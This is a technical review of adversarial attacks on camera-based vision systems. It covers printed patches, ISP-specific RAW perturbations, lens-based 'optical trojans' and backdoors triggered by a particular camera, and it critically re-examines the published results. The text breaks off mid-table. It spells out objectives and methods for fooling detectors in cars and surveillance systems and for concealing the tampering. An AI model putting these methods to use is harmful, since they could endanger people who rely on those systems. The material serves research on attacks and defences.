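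The detector's confidence varied greatly for people with a patch but stayed stable for people without one, which is better evidence that the camera has an effect. Wei and colleagues show these scores in example photos. Reporting the scores for all 20 photos would be more informative than counting how many boxes disappeared.

Even if the differences are real, the test cannot show which part of the camera causes them. The six devices differ in lens, sensor, automatic settings and processing, and they can't all be placed in the same spot. According to Yuan and Zhang, whether a fixed patch works depends on camera movement, the target's pose, distance, the patch's size in the image and the visual surroundings, so small differences in framing could look like differences between cameras. Wei and colleagues also used only one detector, a version of YOLOv5 fine-tuned on a set of pedestrian photos,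 and another detector might rank the cameras differently.

### Do ISPs weaken patches?

Wei and colleagues state that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, and their own method, a patch for unseen cameras, treats the ISP as an opponent. They also tested the effect of processing digitally, using 288 images with 855 people. They pasted patches into the images and applied a simulated ISP at four settings. These are four of the nine rows of success rates, in percent:

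| Patch | Original | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| AdvPatch | 19.7 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| AdvT-shirt | 14.6 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 14.1 |
| T-SEA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 47.4 |

The table contradicts the claim. For the seven older patches in the full comparison, 27 of the 28 rates after ISP processing are higher than the same patch's rate on the original images. The exception is AdvT-shirt, a patch designed for clothing, whose rate drops by half a point at the fourth setting.

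Random noise also succeeds more often after processing, so part of the increase may come from people being harder to detect in the processed images. This does not explain the whole increase, because 25 of the 28 values are still higher than on the original images after the random-noise rate is subtracted at each setting. AdvPatch beat random noise by 12.4 percentage points on the original images and by 14.4 to 23.4 points after processing.

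The average precision results are similar for most patches. Of the 24 values for the older patches other than T-SEA, 23 fell after processing, which means the attack became stronger or the detector became less accurate. However, T-SEA's average precision rose at all four settings, from 21.2% to between 22.8% and 27.0%, so by that measure the ISP weakened it slightly.

Wei and colleagues cite the RAW-based defence by Zhang and colleagues to support their view, but that defence worked against faint digital noise, and mainly through a network that ordinary cameras do not have. Phan and colleagues' finding that an ISP can either destroy or amplify a pattern fits the table better. Another result from Wei and colleagues also fits better: JPEG compression of the physical photos raised the success of a simplified version of their own patch from 70.0% to 90.8%.

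The digital test does not show for certain how real cameras behave, because the pedestrian photos had already been through a real camera's ISP and the simulation processes them a second time. A real camera processes the patch and the rest of the scene together, only once, starting from RAW data.

### Tests where the camera mattered less, or in other ways

*SwitchPatch* (2025) found hardly any difference between cameras. Its patch is designed to leave an object detector's output unchanged until someone shines coloured light on the patch. One colour should then hide the object from the detector, and another should make the detector mislabel it. The overall success rate counts only cases in which all three behaviours work.

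| Camera | Correct without coloured light | Wrong label | Hidden | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel RealSense D435i | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | 82.1% | 60.9% | 90.6% | 54.4% |
| DJI Action 3 | 80.9% | 56.1% | 94.6% | 50.7% |

Although the cameras are quite different (a depth camera, a phone and an action camera), their overall attack success rates are within six percentage points of each other. Time of day had a far larger effect, with overall success of 0.1% in daytime, 48.7% at twilight and 3.6% at night. The RealSense row in the camera comparison is identical to the twilight result, so the cameras were probably compared at twilight, when the attack worked best.

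This is evidence against a general rule that the results of physical attacks vary strongly with the camera. It may not apply to ordinary patches, because coloured light changes a whole region of the picture, and a lens or denoiser can do little to remove that change. The test used only three cameras, all with the same detector, YOLOv5.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed a still scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions and counted the pixels that changed between consecutive shots from the same camera. About 90% changed with a ZED2i stereo camera, 68% to 79% with an iPhone 16, and 72% with a YI dashcam.

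These percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because they count a change of one brightness level, which sensor noise alone can cause, the same as a large one. The largest change in any pixel value ranged from 33 to 78 with the phone and from 88 to 125 with the dashcam. Biton and colleagues tested their printed patches only with the stereo camera. One detector's average confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.55 when they pasted patches in digitally, but only to 0.88 with the prints. The attack therefore lost much of its effect when the patches were printed and photographed, but the experiment doesn't show how that loss differs between cameras.

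Electrical interference gives a clearer example of camera processing hindering an attack. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes an attack that injects interference through the ground line of a camera's power supply, adding stripes to the picture. It worked on all eight surveillance cameras tested, and on six of them it made the model misidentify every frame. Strong stripes were harder to produce on a Panasonic camera, which the paper attributes to the camera's adaptive noise reduction. Because the stripes arise inside the camera, this result does not show that the same noise reduction would weaken a printed patch.

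Even studies that set out to control their conditions can overlook the camera. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises physical tests for being unsystematic and using success rates that do not allow fair comparisons. Its list of factors that influence a patch includes pose, clothing, scene, lighting, and the patch's position, size and orientation, but not the camera. None of the camera comparisons discussed here tests a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images.

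### Commercial systems

Commercial products make the comparison harder because a tester usually sees only the final answer. The face-recognition test by Leonenkova and colleagues included a useful control, in which the camera still recognised the person when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. But the test used only one commercial camera, so it cannot show whether the attack would work on others.

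In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, and computed each attack on two detectors. They then drove the cars towards stop signs and 25 mph signs that had the printed patches on them. Because not every car recognises both kinds of sign, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, with three runs of each.

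In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign on every run. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested the attacks on research models. Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely, since three failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 71%.

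Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory lowered the overall success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for only a second, and still had it in memory a minute after it disappeared. They deleted it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one correct reading defeats it.

Only two of the cars recognise stop signs. The attacks fooled the one with a memory and not the other, so memory does not explain this difference. The cause could be the camera, the recognition model or another part of the system. Wang and colleagues do not disclose which car is which, so readers cannot look up the hardware.

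*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate on two commercial systems, with ten runs per scenario. The attack makes the car display a sign that is not there, such as a 5 km/h speed limit. The car's memory helps the attacker here, because a single wrong reading during the approach is enough. The different goals could account for much of the gap between 97% and 6.67%, regardless of which cameras the cars use.

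## Attacks built to work on one camera only

Differences between cameras can spoil an adversarial patch, but an attacker can also exploit them. A camera-specific attack makes a model fail with one camera pipeline but not with others. Anyone who investigates the failure with a different camera, or reprocesses the recorded data with different software, may therefore find nothing wrong. Phan and colleagues built what they describe as the first attacks of this kind.

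### Learning the ISP's gradients

An attacker who follows gradients needs to know how the perturbation changes the loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. If *x* is a RAW image and δ is the perturbation added to it, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x+\delta)}\cdot\frac{\partial h(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta}$$

The attacker can calculate ∂*L*/∂*h* from the classifier. The other factor describes how the ISP's output responds to small changes in the RAW image, and the attacker can't read it from a hardware ISP.

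The attacker could estimate the gradient by making many small changes and observing the results. Phan and colleagues rejected this because it takes a few thousand trials per image, and each trial took 3 seconds on their equipment, or 5 seconds when the lens was part of the test. At 3,000 trials of 3 seconds each, one image would take two and a half hours, and a thousand images would take more than three months.

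They trained a proxy ISP instead, adapting a method that Mannan, Heide and other researchers had developed for tuning ISP settings. They ran RAW images through the real ISP and trained a neural network to produce the same RGB pictures from those images. The network's first layer fills in the missing colours by bilinear interpolation, which made training more stable and the proxy more accurate. The remaining layers form a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in steps and enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from each shrinking step to the matching enlarging step. The shrunken versions help the network imitate operations that depend on a wide area, such as local tone mapping.

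Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the two outputs:

$$L_1=\frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h(x_i)-\tilde h(x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

Here *h* is the real ISP, *h̃* is the proxy, and *N* is the number of RAW images, each with *d* pixels. Phan and colleagues used 4,200 images for training and 500 for validation. At 3 seconds per image, collecting all 4,700 would take about four hours, and the attacker only has to do this once.

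### Why a proxy that looks right can mislead

The L1 loss compares the two outputs' values, but an attack depends on their slopes. Suppose the real ISP returns *x* unchanged, for *x* between 0 and 1, and the proxy returns *x* + 0.001 sin(2000*x*). The outputs never differ by more than 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. But the real slope is always 1, while the proxy's slope is 1 + 2 cos(2000*x*), which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative for a third of all inputs.

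Such errors matter because Phan and colleagues used PGD, which repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\right)$$

and keeps every value of δ within a limit ε. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so wherever the proxy's slope has the wrong sign, PGD moves that value in the wrong direction by a full step.

The proxy's training images are another source of error because they contain no adversarial patterns. Even if the proxy matches the real ISP on every ordinary photograph, the ISP may remove a faint pattern that the proxy preserves. PGD will then tend to find patterns that fool the classifier only when the proxy processes the image.

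Phan and colleagues corrected this by retraining the proxy on perturbed images. For each image to be attacked, they chose a random perturbation strength and a random wrong label, ran PGD against the existing proxy, and sent the perturbed RAW image through the real ISP. They repeated this several times per image and fine-tuned the proxy on the new input-output pairs. The resulting "local proxy" approximates how the real ISP processes the kinds of patterns the attack produces.

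The local proxy raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation strength tested, on both hardware ISPs. For up to 90% of images, the classifier's confidence with the local proxy was within 0.1 of its confidence with the real chip.

This retraining used the same images that Phan and colleagues then attacked. That is realistic if the attacker has the images in advance. It would be much harder with live video from a moving car, where each frame is new and the attacker has no time to retrain.

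### Changing one prediction and preserving the others

To make the attack camera-specific, Phan and colleagues add a penalty for disturbing the other pipelines. In the notation used here, they minimise

$$\underbrace{L\big(g(\hat h(x+\delta)),\,t\big)}_{\text{change the chosen pipeline}}+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\underbrace{L\big(g(\hat h_i(x+\delta)),\,g(h_i(x))\big)}_{\text{preserve pipeline } i}$$

where *ĥ* is the local proxy for the ISP under attack, *ĥ_i* are the local proxies for the others, *g* is the classifier and *t* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. *L* is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier's probabilities match the desired ones. All the weights λ*_i* were 1.

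The "change" term falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong label. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.05 when it is 95%. The "preserve" term is lowest when the other pipeline gives every label the same probability as for the clean image. If the clean image was 90% "swan" and 10% "goose", the term is 0.33 if those probabilities stay the same, 0.69 if the perturbation makes them 50–50, and 2.08 if they swap. The "preserve" term therefore penalises even a loss of confidence on the other pipelines.

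Phan and colleagues first required that the attack cause no change on the other pipelines. They replaced this constraint with a penalty because the constrained problem is hard to solve and may allow only weak attacks. The penalty covers only the pipelines included in it, so the attacker needs access to those cameras too, and the effect on any other camera is unknown.

### Results on four ISPs

Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on a monitor and captured them as RAW images with a FLIR Blackfly S camera on a tripod. They added the perturbation to the RAW data, ran it through an ISP, shrank the picture to 224 × 224 pixels and gave it to ResNet-101, an image classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier on ISP outputs so that unfamiliar colours alone would not cause errors.

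Two of the ISPs were hardware designs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, both of which include denoising and tone mapping. The other two were simple programs. One applied only white balance and bilinear demosaicing, and the other did the same and then applied a bilateral filter.

The perturbation could change each RAW value by up to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, about 3% of the range. With the tone curve from the earlier exposure example, an increase of that size would add about 5 grey levels in a mid-tone and about 50 in pure black. How an ISP handles dark areas can therefore matter a lot. In one attack on the Movidius, the ARM chip suppressed the perturbation in a black area of the picture, but the other ISPs did not.

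Each cell of the table gives two percentages, the first for an ordinary attack (computed without the "preserve" terms) and the second for a camera-specific attack. These are success rates where the two ISPs match and transfer rates elsewhere.

| Attack computed for | Movidius | ARM Mali | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius | 93.5 / 92.2 | 28.4 / 4.3 | 31.3 / 0.0 | 39.7 / 0.0 |
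| ARM Mali | 34.3 / 4.8 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 14.5 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8 / 4.7 | 18.9 / 4.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 | 94.3 / 0.0 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 / 4.8 | 23.3 / 4.2 | 40.4 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 98.2 |

Even without the "preserve" terms, most attacks lost much of their effect on another ISP, with transfer rates of 14.5% to 40.4%. The exception was transfer from the bilateral-filter ISP to the one without the filter, at 94.3%. The rate in the opposite direction was only 40.4%, probably because a pattern strong enough to survive the filter also works without it, while a pattern computed without the filter may rely on faint detail that the filter smooths away. The filter averages neighbouring values that differ by much less than 14% of the range, and the perturbation could change each value by only 3%.

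The camera-specific attacks still succeeded at least 92.2% of the time on their own ISP, but their success rate on other ISPs fell to 4.8% or less. No attack transferred to a software ISP. Some still transferred to the hardware ISPs, probably because of errors in the proxies, since the software ISPs are simple enough for their gradients to be computed exactly. In one example, the classifier labelled a Japanese spaniel "missile" with 95% confidence after the Movidius processed the image. When the other three ISPs processed the same RAW data, the classifier recognised the breed with 89% to 95% confidence.

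An attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, but it counts as transferring if it causes any wrong label on another ISP. The fall from 93.5% to 28.4% for the Movidius attack on the ARM chip may understate how much control the attacker loses, because the 28.4% may include wrong labels the attacker didn't choose. The broader definition of transfer also makes the low transfer rates of the camera-specific attacks more convincing.

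The transfer rate also doesn't count changes in the classifier's confidence that don't cause an error. With the ARM chip, the same ordinary Movidius attack shifted confidence by more than 0.15 on 50.6% of images, nearly twice the share that the classifier got wrong. Camera-specific attacks caused such a shift on at most 7.1% of images with any ISP other than their target.

A stricter score combines these criteria by requiring the chosen label on the attacked ISP, no change of label on the others, and a confidence shift below 0.15. By this measure, the camera-specific attacks succeeded on 87.6% of images for the Movidius, 88.9% for the ARM chip, and 91.4% and 92.1% for the software ISPs.

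This experiment isolates the ISP's effect better than the phone and camera comparisons described earlier, because the scene, lens, sensor and RAW data were the same. The ISP alone could determine whether a perturbation fooled the classifier. However, Phan and colleagues designed these perturbations to exploit differences between ISPs, so the results don't show how much an ordinary printed patch's success would vary from one ISP to another.

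### The lens version

In the lens version, the attacker changes only what the monitor displays, and the camera captures the perturbation as light. The proxy imitates the whole path from the displayed image to the finished picture, including the lens, sensor and ISP. The Fujinon lens and the plastic triplet both fed the same model of ARM ISP. Phan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8% of the display's range, about 20 grey levels, to make up for contrast lost during capture.

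Attacks built to work only through the Fujinon lens succeeded on 90.7% of images with that lens and transferred to the triplet on 4.5%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary attacks. Attacks built only for the triplet succeeded on 91.5% and transferred to the Fujinon on 5.2%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary attacks. By the stricter combined score, the lens-specific attacks succeeded on 82.6% and 83.9% of images respectively, somewhat less often than the ISP attacks.

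The 34.3% figure needs some caution because it and the share of images with a confidence shift, 46.1%, exactly match the pair reported for ARM attacks on the Movidius. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. The difference in focal length may explain part of the low transfer.

In a separate test, Phan and colleagues computed attacks with and without a model of the camera, using the triplet lens and the same perturbation limit. After capture, 0.1% of the attacks computed without the camera model produced the chosen label, compared with up to 95% with it. Some of the failed attacks may have caused other errors, which this measure doesn't count. An experimenter who photographed only the attacks made without a camera model might conclude that the classifier is robust, when the attacks failed because the perturbations did not suit the camera.

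### What the attacker has to control

Earlier, the formula *h*(*o*(*s*)) + δ described a digital attack, and *h*(*o*(*s* + δ)) described a physical one. The ISP version is *h*(*o*(*s*) + δ), because it changes the RAW data in memory after the sensor has recorded the scene. Phan and colleagues call it a "physical ISP attack", and the 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* also lists the work among physical attacks. By the definition used here, only the lens version is a physical attack.

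An attacker might reach the RAW data through the cable between the camera and the computer. In their review of vehicle cameras, Kühr and colleagues describe an attack that injects manipulated image data through that connection. Someone with that much access could replace the whole picture, so the main advantage of a camera-specific perturbation would be concealment, because an engineer who processed the saved RAW files with different software might get the correct label.

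The lens version needs no access to the camera's data during the attack, but the attacker has to control the entire scene. Phan and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each picture, and it covered the whole image displayed on a monitor. They mounted the camera on a tripod and pointed it at the centre of the monitor. They did not test printed patches, different viewing angles or moving objects, so it is uncertain whether a wearable patch could work on one brand of camera and not on another.

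### Hiding a second picture in the RAW data

In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) also alter RAW data, but their attack exploits the step that shrinks the picture for the model. A nearest-neighbour filter that reduces a 2736 × 1824 picture to a height of 480 pixels keeps about one pixel in 14. If an attacker changes just those pixels, the full picture can still show a dog while the small one shows a cat. Other researchers had already done this with finished RGB images, but Li and Chen look for RAW data that an ISP will turn into such a picture.

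They minimise

$$\frac{1}{mn}\lVert h(S_R)-h(A_R)\rVert_2^2+\frac{c}{m'n'}\lVert T-\mathrm{scale}(h(A_R))\rVert_2^2$$

where *S_R* is the original RAW image, *A_R* is the altered one and *T* is the picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. The full picture has *m* × *n* pixels and the small one *m′* × *n′*. The expression before the plus sign keeps the full picture close to the original, and the one after it makes the small picture resemble *T*. A larger *c* produces a closer match to *T* but leaves more visible traces in the full picture. Li and Chen settled on 2.5.

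For ISPs without usable gradients, the attack also uses a trained proxy, but this one has no separate demosaicing layer. Its training loss combines the squared difference between the proxy's pictures and the ISP's, a measure of their structural similarity, and a comparison of their features from another neural network. All three terms reward output that looks like the ISP's, and the proxy is not retrained on perturbed images. The attack still worked on OpenISP, an open-source software ISP. In the main test, all 100 altered RAW images produced small pictures that the classifier labelled as the attacker intended.

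This 100% rate includes attacks regardless of how visible the changes were. Li and Chen also set an upper limit of 0.025 on the distance between the original and altered data. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the average distance was below the limit for all five target pictures, but with bicubic scaling it was slightly above it for two. If the distance is the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, as in their formula, the limit allows a typical change of 16% of the range, whereas Phan and colleagues allowed a change of at most 3% for any RAW value.

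The success rate fell to zero when Li and Chen applied an averaging or median filter to the altered RAW data. Some of the filtered pictures still received the wrong label, because the filters also damaged the original content. A hardware ISP with strong denoising might also weaken the attack, but Li and Chen tested only software ISPs.

They also did not check whether the altered data leaves other ISPs unaffected, so the results don't show that the attack is specific to one camera. The attack may depend more on the model's input size and scaling method, since a different size would keep different pixels. In further tests, they tailored the attack to five recognition systems with their own input sizes, including a commercial animal classifier from Baidu, and assumed that each system received its pictures from OpenISP.

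### Changing the lens or the model instead

An attacker who can tamper with a camera before it reaches the buyer could make it vulnerable to a particular patch. *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?* (Boloor, Wu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a lens with a patterned mask inside. The mask changes the lens's point spread function so that a small patch fools the classifier more often, while pictures without the patch remain nearly as easy to classify.

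The optimisation alternates between the mask and the patches. A weight in the objective sets how much loss of accuracy on clean images is acceptable. A mask can only block light or let it through, so the blur weights cannot be negative. The simulation scales the blur weights to add up to 1. It also varies the blur and adds sensor noise so that the attack does not rely on perfect conditions.

The average success rate rose from 31% with a normal lens to 44% with the altered one across the six pairs of original and target classes that Boloor and colleagues list. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. The gain was only 3 percentage points for making a dog look like a cat, but 26 points for making a dog look like a truck. These results are simulated, and building the mask could introduce errors that the simulation leaves out. Boloor and colleagues also propose detecting such a lens by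 estimating its blur and checking whether the weights have an unusual distribution.

*Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that alters the model rather than the scene or the camera. The attacker trains the model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, which here is the camera that took the photo. The model gives the attacker's chosen label to photos from one phone and classifies photos from other phones normally. The attacker has to control the model's training but doesn't change any pixels.

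The backdoor relies on a "camera fingerprint", the combined traces of sensor defects, demosaicing, white balance, compression and other processing. Guo, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 21,500 images of 12 objects, taken with ten smartphone models. Changing only the training labels did not work well with standard classifiers, which mostly learn what a picture shows. The researchers therefore trained a network to identify the camera and used part of it to build a classifier with the backdoor. They then trained a standard classifier to copy the backdoored classifier's behaviour. They report success rates comparable to those of conventional backdoors. The dataset covers different phone models, so it is unclear whether the trigger would distinguish between two phones of the same model.

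*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explores a similar attack in which the trigger is the computer that runs the model. A model's numerical results differ slightly between processors, but this rarely affects a prediction. An attacker who can alter the model may be able to exploit these differences so that selected inputs cause errors only on certain devices. In the phone tests by Cidon and colleagues, the processors made almost no difference, but nobody had tampered with that model. Anyone using a model from an untrusted source to compare cameras should therefore run it on the same hardware for every camera.

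## Attacks trained to work on unseen cameras

An attacker who prints a patch rarely knows which camera will record it, so a camera-agnostic attack has to work on cameras the attacker did not use to make it. Attackers usually vary the image during optimisation, hoping that some of the variations will resemble the changes the real camera makes.

### Averaging over random changes

The standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). The attacker chooses a set *T* of random changes and looks for the picture *x′* that does best on average:

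$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

*t* is one random change, *x* is the original picture, and *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label *y*\*. The term after the minus sign penalises visible colour differences. These are measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive. At every step, the attacker draws new random changes and follows the gradient averaged over them.

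Athalye and colleagues used EOT to design colourings that would make a classifier label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle and a 3D-printed baseball as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photos, gave another wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier labelled prints without the attack correctly every time.

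The table shows the main changes used for these objects, with colour values between 0 and 1. The last column is a rough match, because Athalye and colleagues included the single-channel changes to account for printing errors.

| Random change | Range | Similar camera effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | Size in the picture |
| Multiply all values | 0.5 to 2.0 | Exposure |
| Add to all values | −0.15 to 0.15 | Stray light, black level |
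| Multiply one channel | 0.7 to 1.3 | White balance |
| Add to one channel | −0.15 to 0.15 | Colour cast |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | Sensor noise |

Some of these ranges are wide. Doubling the output values corresponds to about 2.2 stops of exposure with the tone curve from the earlier exposure example. The distance range is narrow, changing the object's apparent size by only about 20%.

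None of the changes simulates lens blur, demosaicing, sharpening or compression. Strong noise may indirectly make a pattern more robust to some of these, because a pattern that works under random fluctuations of up to 25 grey levels cannot depend on faint detail. Athalye and colleagues call their model of rendering and capture a "crude approximation", and EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen set of changes. They also found that a wider set generally requires a larger perturbation. For a printed patch, which can already use any colour, a wider set may instead weaken the attack. In the long-distance tests by Cheng and colleagues, tripling the strength of the random changes more than halved the success rate.

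Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is still common. In 2026, Yuan and Zhang wrote that patch attacks usually sample changes in rotation, scaling, translation, perspective and brightness. Of these, only brightness is closely related to the camera's processing.

### Learning from photographs

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, trained an image-to-image translation network to simulate how a digital image changes by the time it has been photographed. The attacker can then account for these changes while computing the perturbation. The researchers tested the method with more than 3,000 photos taken by hand, and report that it beat existing attacks by a large margin and transferred well.

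A network of this kind can learn any consistent difference between files and photos, including printer colours, lens blur, denoising and compression, so it models more of the camera's effects than the usual random changes do. But it learns these differences together, from whichever cameras took its training photos, so the attacker can't adjust it to represent a different lens or ISP. The colour mapping in *TRAP* has the same limitation and models only colour.

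Some attackers fit the attack to known equipment. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) describes a projector attack on face recognition that accounts for the devices' resolution and colours. Its similarity scores were, on average, only 14% lower in physical tests than in digital ones.

Biton and colleagues argue that attackers must learn patches in the physical domain, because a patch that succeeds in a digital test may fail when printed. Their own printed patches showed this risk, but a patch learned through one camera may also come to depend on that camera. The next attack was optimised digitally, without a real camera, and its printed patch succeeded on all six cameras tested.

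### A patch trained against an adjustable ISP

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP), the attack for which they ran the six-camera test described earlier. They trained a proxy ISP to imitate a software ISP at many settings, whereas Phan and colleagues had imitated particular hardware chips. The proxy takes as input an image and six numbers that control colour, tone and denoising.

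The CAP project page lists the six parameters. Their ranges are in the supplement to *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later attack by some of the same researchers. The ranges probably apply to CAP too, because ProjAttacker's proxy has the same six parameters and was also trained on 2,270 image pairs made with the same ISP simulator.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 64 to 256 |
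| Hue and saturation | 64 to 256 |
| Gamma (shape of the tone curve) | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Colour correction matrix | 512 to 1,024 |
| Spatial filtering | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Non-local means | 1 to 32 |

The last two parameters control denoising by non-local means, which averages small areas that look alike, even if they are some distance apart. The ranges are in the simulator's own units, but gamma gives an idea of how wide they are. If the simulator raises each value to the power of gamma, a value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.25 to 0.76.

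Wei and colleagues treat the ISP as an opponent:

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\Theta}\ L\Big(g\big(x\oplus\tilde h(P,\Theta)\big),\,y\Big)$$

*P* is the patch, Θ the six ISP parameters, *h̃* the proxy, *g* the detector and *y* the correct detections, and ⊕ means pasting the patch onto the people in photograph *x*. *L* measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer, so the attacker wants it to be high. The optimiser changes the patch for 20 steps to raise *L* while holding the ISP parameters fixed, then changes the parameters for 20 steps to lower *L* while holding the patch fixed. It alternates between these two phases over 100 passes through the training data.

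EOT optimises a patch's average success across ISP settings. Suppose one patch succeeds 90% of the time on nine settings and never on a tenth, while another succeeds 75% of the time on all ten. EOT should favour the first, which averages 81%. Alternating optimisation should favour the second because its worst case is better, although the method tries only one setting at a time and may miss the worst one.

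The simulation also simplifies the camera. The proxy processes the patch alone, before the optimiser pastes it into a finished photograph, so the ISP settings cannot change the person or the background. The proxy also denoises the patch at its full design size of 300 × 300 pixels. A filter five pixels wide covers a sixtieth of the patch's width at that size, but it would cover an eighteenth if a camera recorded the patch 90 pixels wide. The simulated denoising may therefore remove less of the pattern than a real camera would.

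### What the alternating rounds added

Wei and colleagues printed three versions of their patch. They made one without the proxy ISP and one with the proxy set at random, which amounts to EOT over ISP settings. The third used the full method. The ASR figures, in percent, come from 20 photos per camera and version:

| Camera | Without ISP | Random ISP settings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 55 | 75 | 95 |
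| Canon | 70 | 65 | 95 |
| iPhone | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Redmi | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| Huawei | 85 | 80 | 100 |
| Samsung | 75 | 50 | 95 |
| Mean | 70.0 | 68.3 | 95.8 |

Random ISP settings did not raise the average or make the results more even, since the highest and lowest rates are 30 points apart in both of the first two columns. With the alternating rounds, the patch worked in 115 of 120 photos, compared with 84 without the ISP. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance if the photos were independent, and would occur only a few percent of the time even if each session's five photos counted as one.

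Wei and colleagues tested one printed patch per version, and two runs of the same optimisation can produce patches of different strength, so luck could have affected the results however many photos they took. Luck is a less likely explanation for the full method's lead, because it also led in the digital test. The detector's average precision there was 52.8% with the version made without the ISP, 45.5% with random settings and 37.7% with the full method. Random settings also helped in that test, so their failure to help in the physical test may be partly bad luck.

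Wei and colleagues also conclude that the full method is more stable across cameras, but their experiment provides no clear evidence that the success of any of the three versions depends on the camera. The full method's success rates do vary less, but rates near 100% have little room to vary. With 20 photos per camera, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at a true rate of 70%, and 4 or 5 points at 96%. The observed standard deviations are 10 points without the ISP, 9 with random settings and 3 with the full method.

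The detector's confidence scores are weak evidence of such a dependence. In one set of example photos, the person wearing the version made without the ISP scored 0.92 on the Redmi but below the detection threshold of 0.25 on the iPhone. More scores would be needed to show a consistent difference.

For an attacker, the high success rate on all six cameras matters more than how much the rate varied between them. The lowest result, 18 of 20 photos on the Redmi, is compatible with a true success rate between 68% and 99%. Wei and colleagues used none of the six cameras to optimise the patch, but they did optimise it against the same YOLOv5 model that they used in the test.

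### Most of the lead over AdvPatch came from something else

In the same test, AdvPatch succeeded in 17.5% of the photos, and the version of CAP made without an ISP succeeded in 70.0%. About two thirds of the full method's advantage over AdvPatch is therefore present without any camera simulation in the optimisation.

The choice of detector could explain much of the difference. If Wei and colleagues printed the original YOLOv2 design instead of recomputing it for their YOLOv5 model, AdvPatch had to transfer to a different detector. The two attacks may also differ in their objectives, training pictures and random changes. Comparing the full method with AdvPatch mixes these factors with the effect of modelling the camera, so comparing the three versions of CAP with each other is much fairer.

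The digital tests also show that CAP is stronger than the older patches, but they don't show that it is more consistent across ISP settings. Its ASR was 54.4% on the original images and 64.5%, 73.8%, 57.4% and 68.2% with the four simulated ISP settings, a range of 19.4 points. The range was similar for AdvPatch (18.6 points) and smaller for T-SEA (8.5 points).

CAP worked better in print than as a digital file (95.8% against 54.4%), which is unusual for a patch. One reason may be the minimum score for counting a detection, which was 0.001 in the digital comparison and 0.25 in the physical one. A patch that only lowered a person's score to 0.1 would therefore fail digitally and succeed physically. But AdvPatch had the same advantage and did slightly worse in print, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The physical test also used a simple scene with one patched person, while the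 digital set shows many people in varied photographs.

### Compression, patch removal and retraining

Wei and colleagues tested three defences against all three versions of CAP. The table shows the physical ASR in percent. For the last three rows, they retrained the detector on images attacked with one version and then tested it against all three.

| Defence | Without ISP | Random ISP settings | Full method |
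|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 68.3 | 95.8 |
| JPEG compression | 90.8 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
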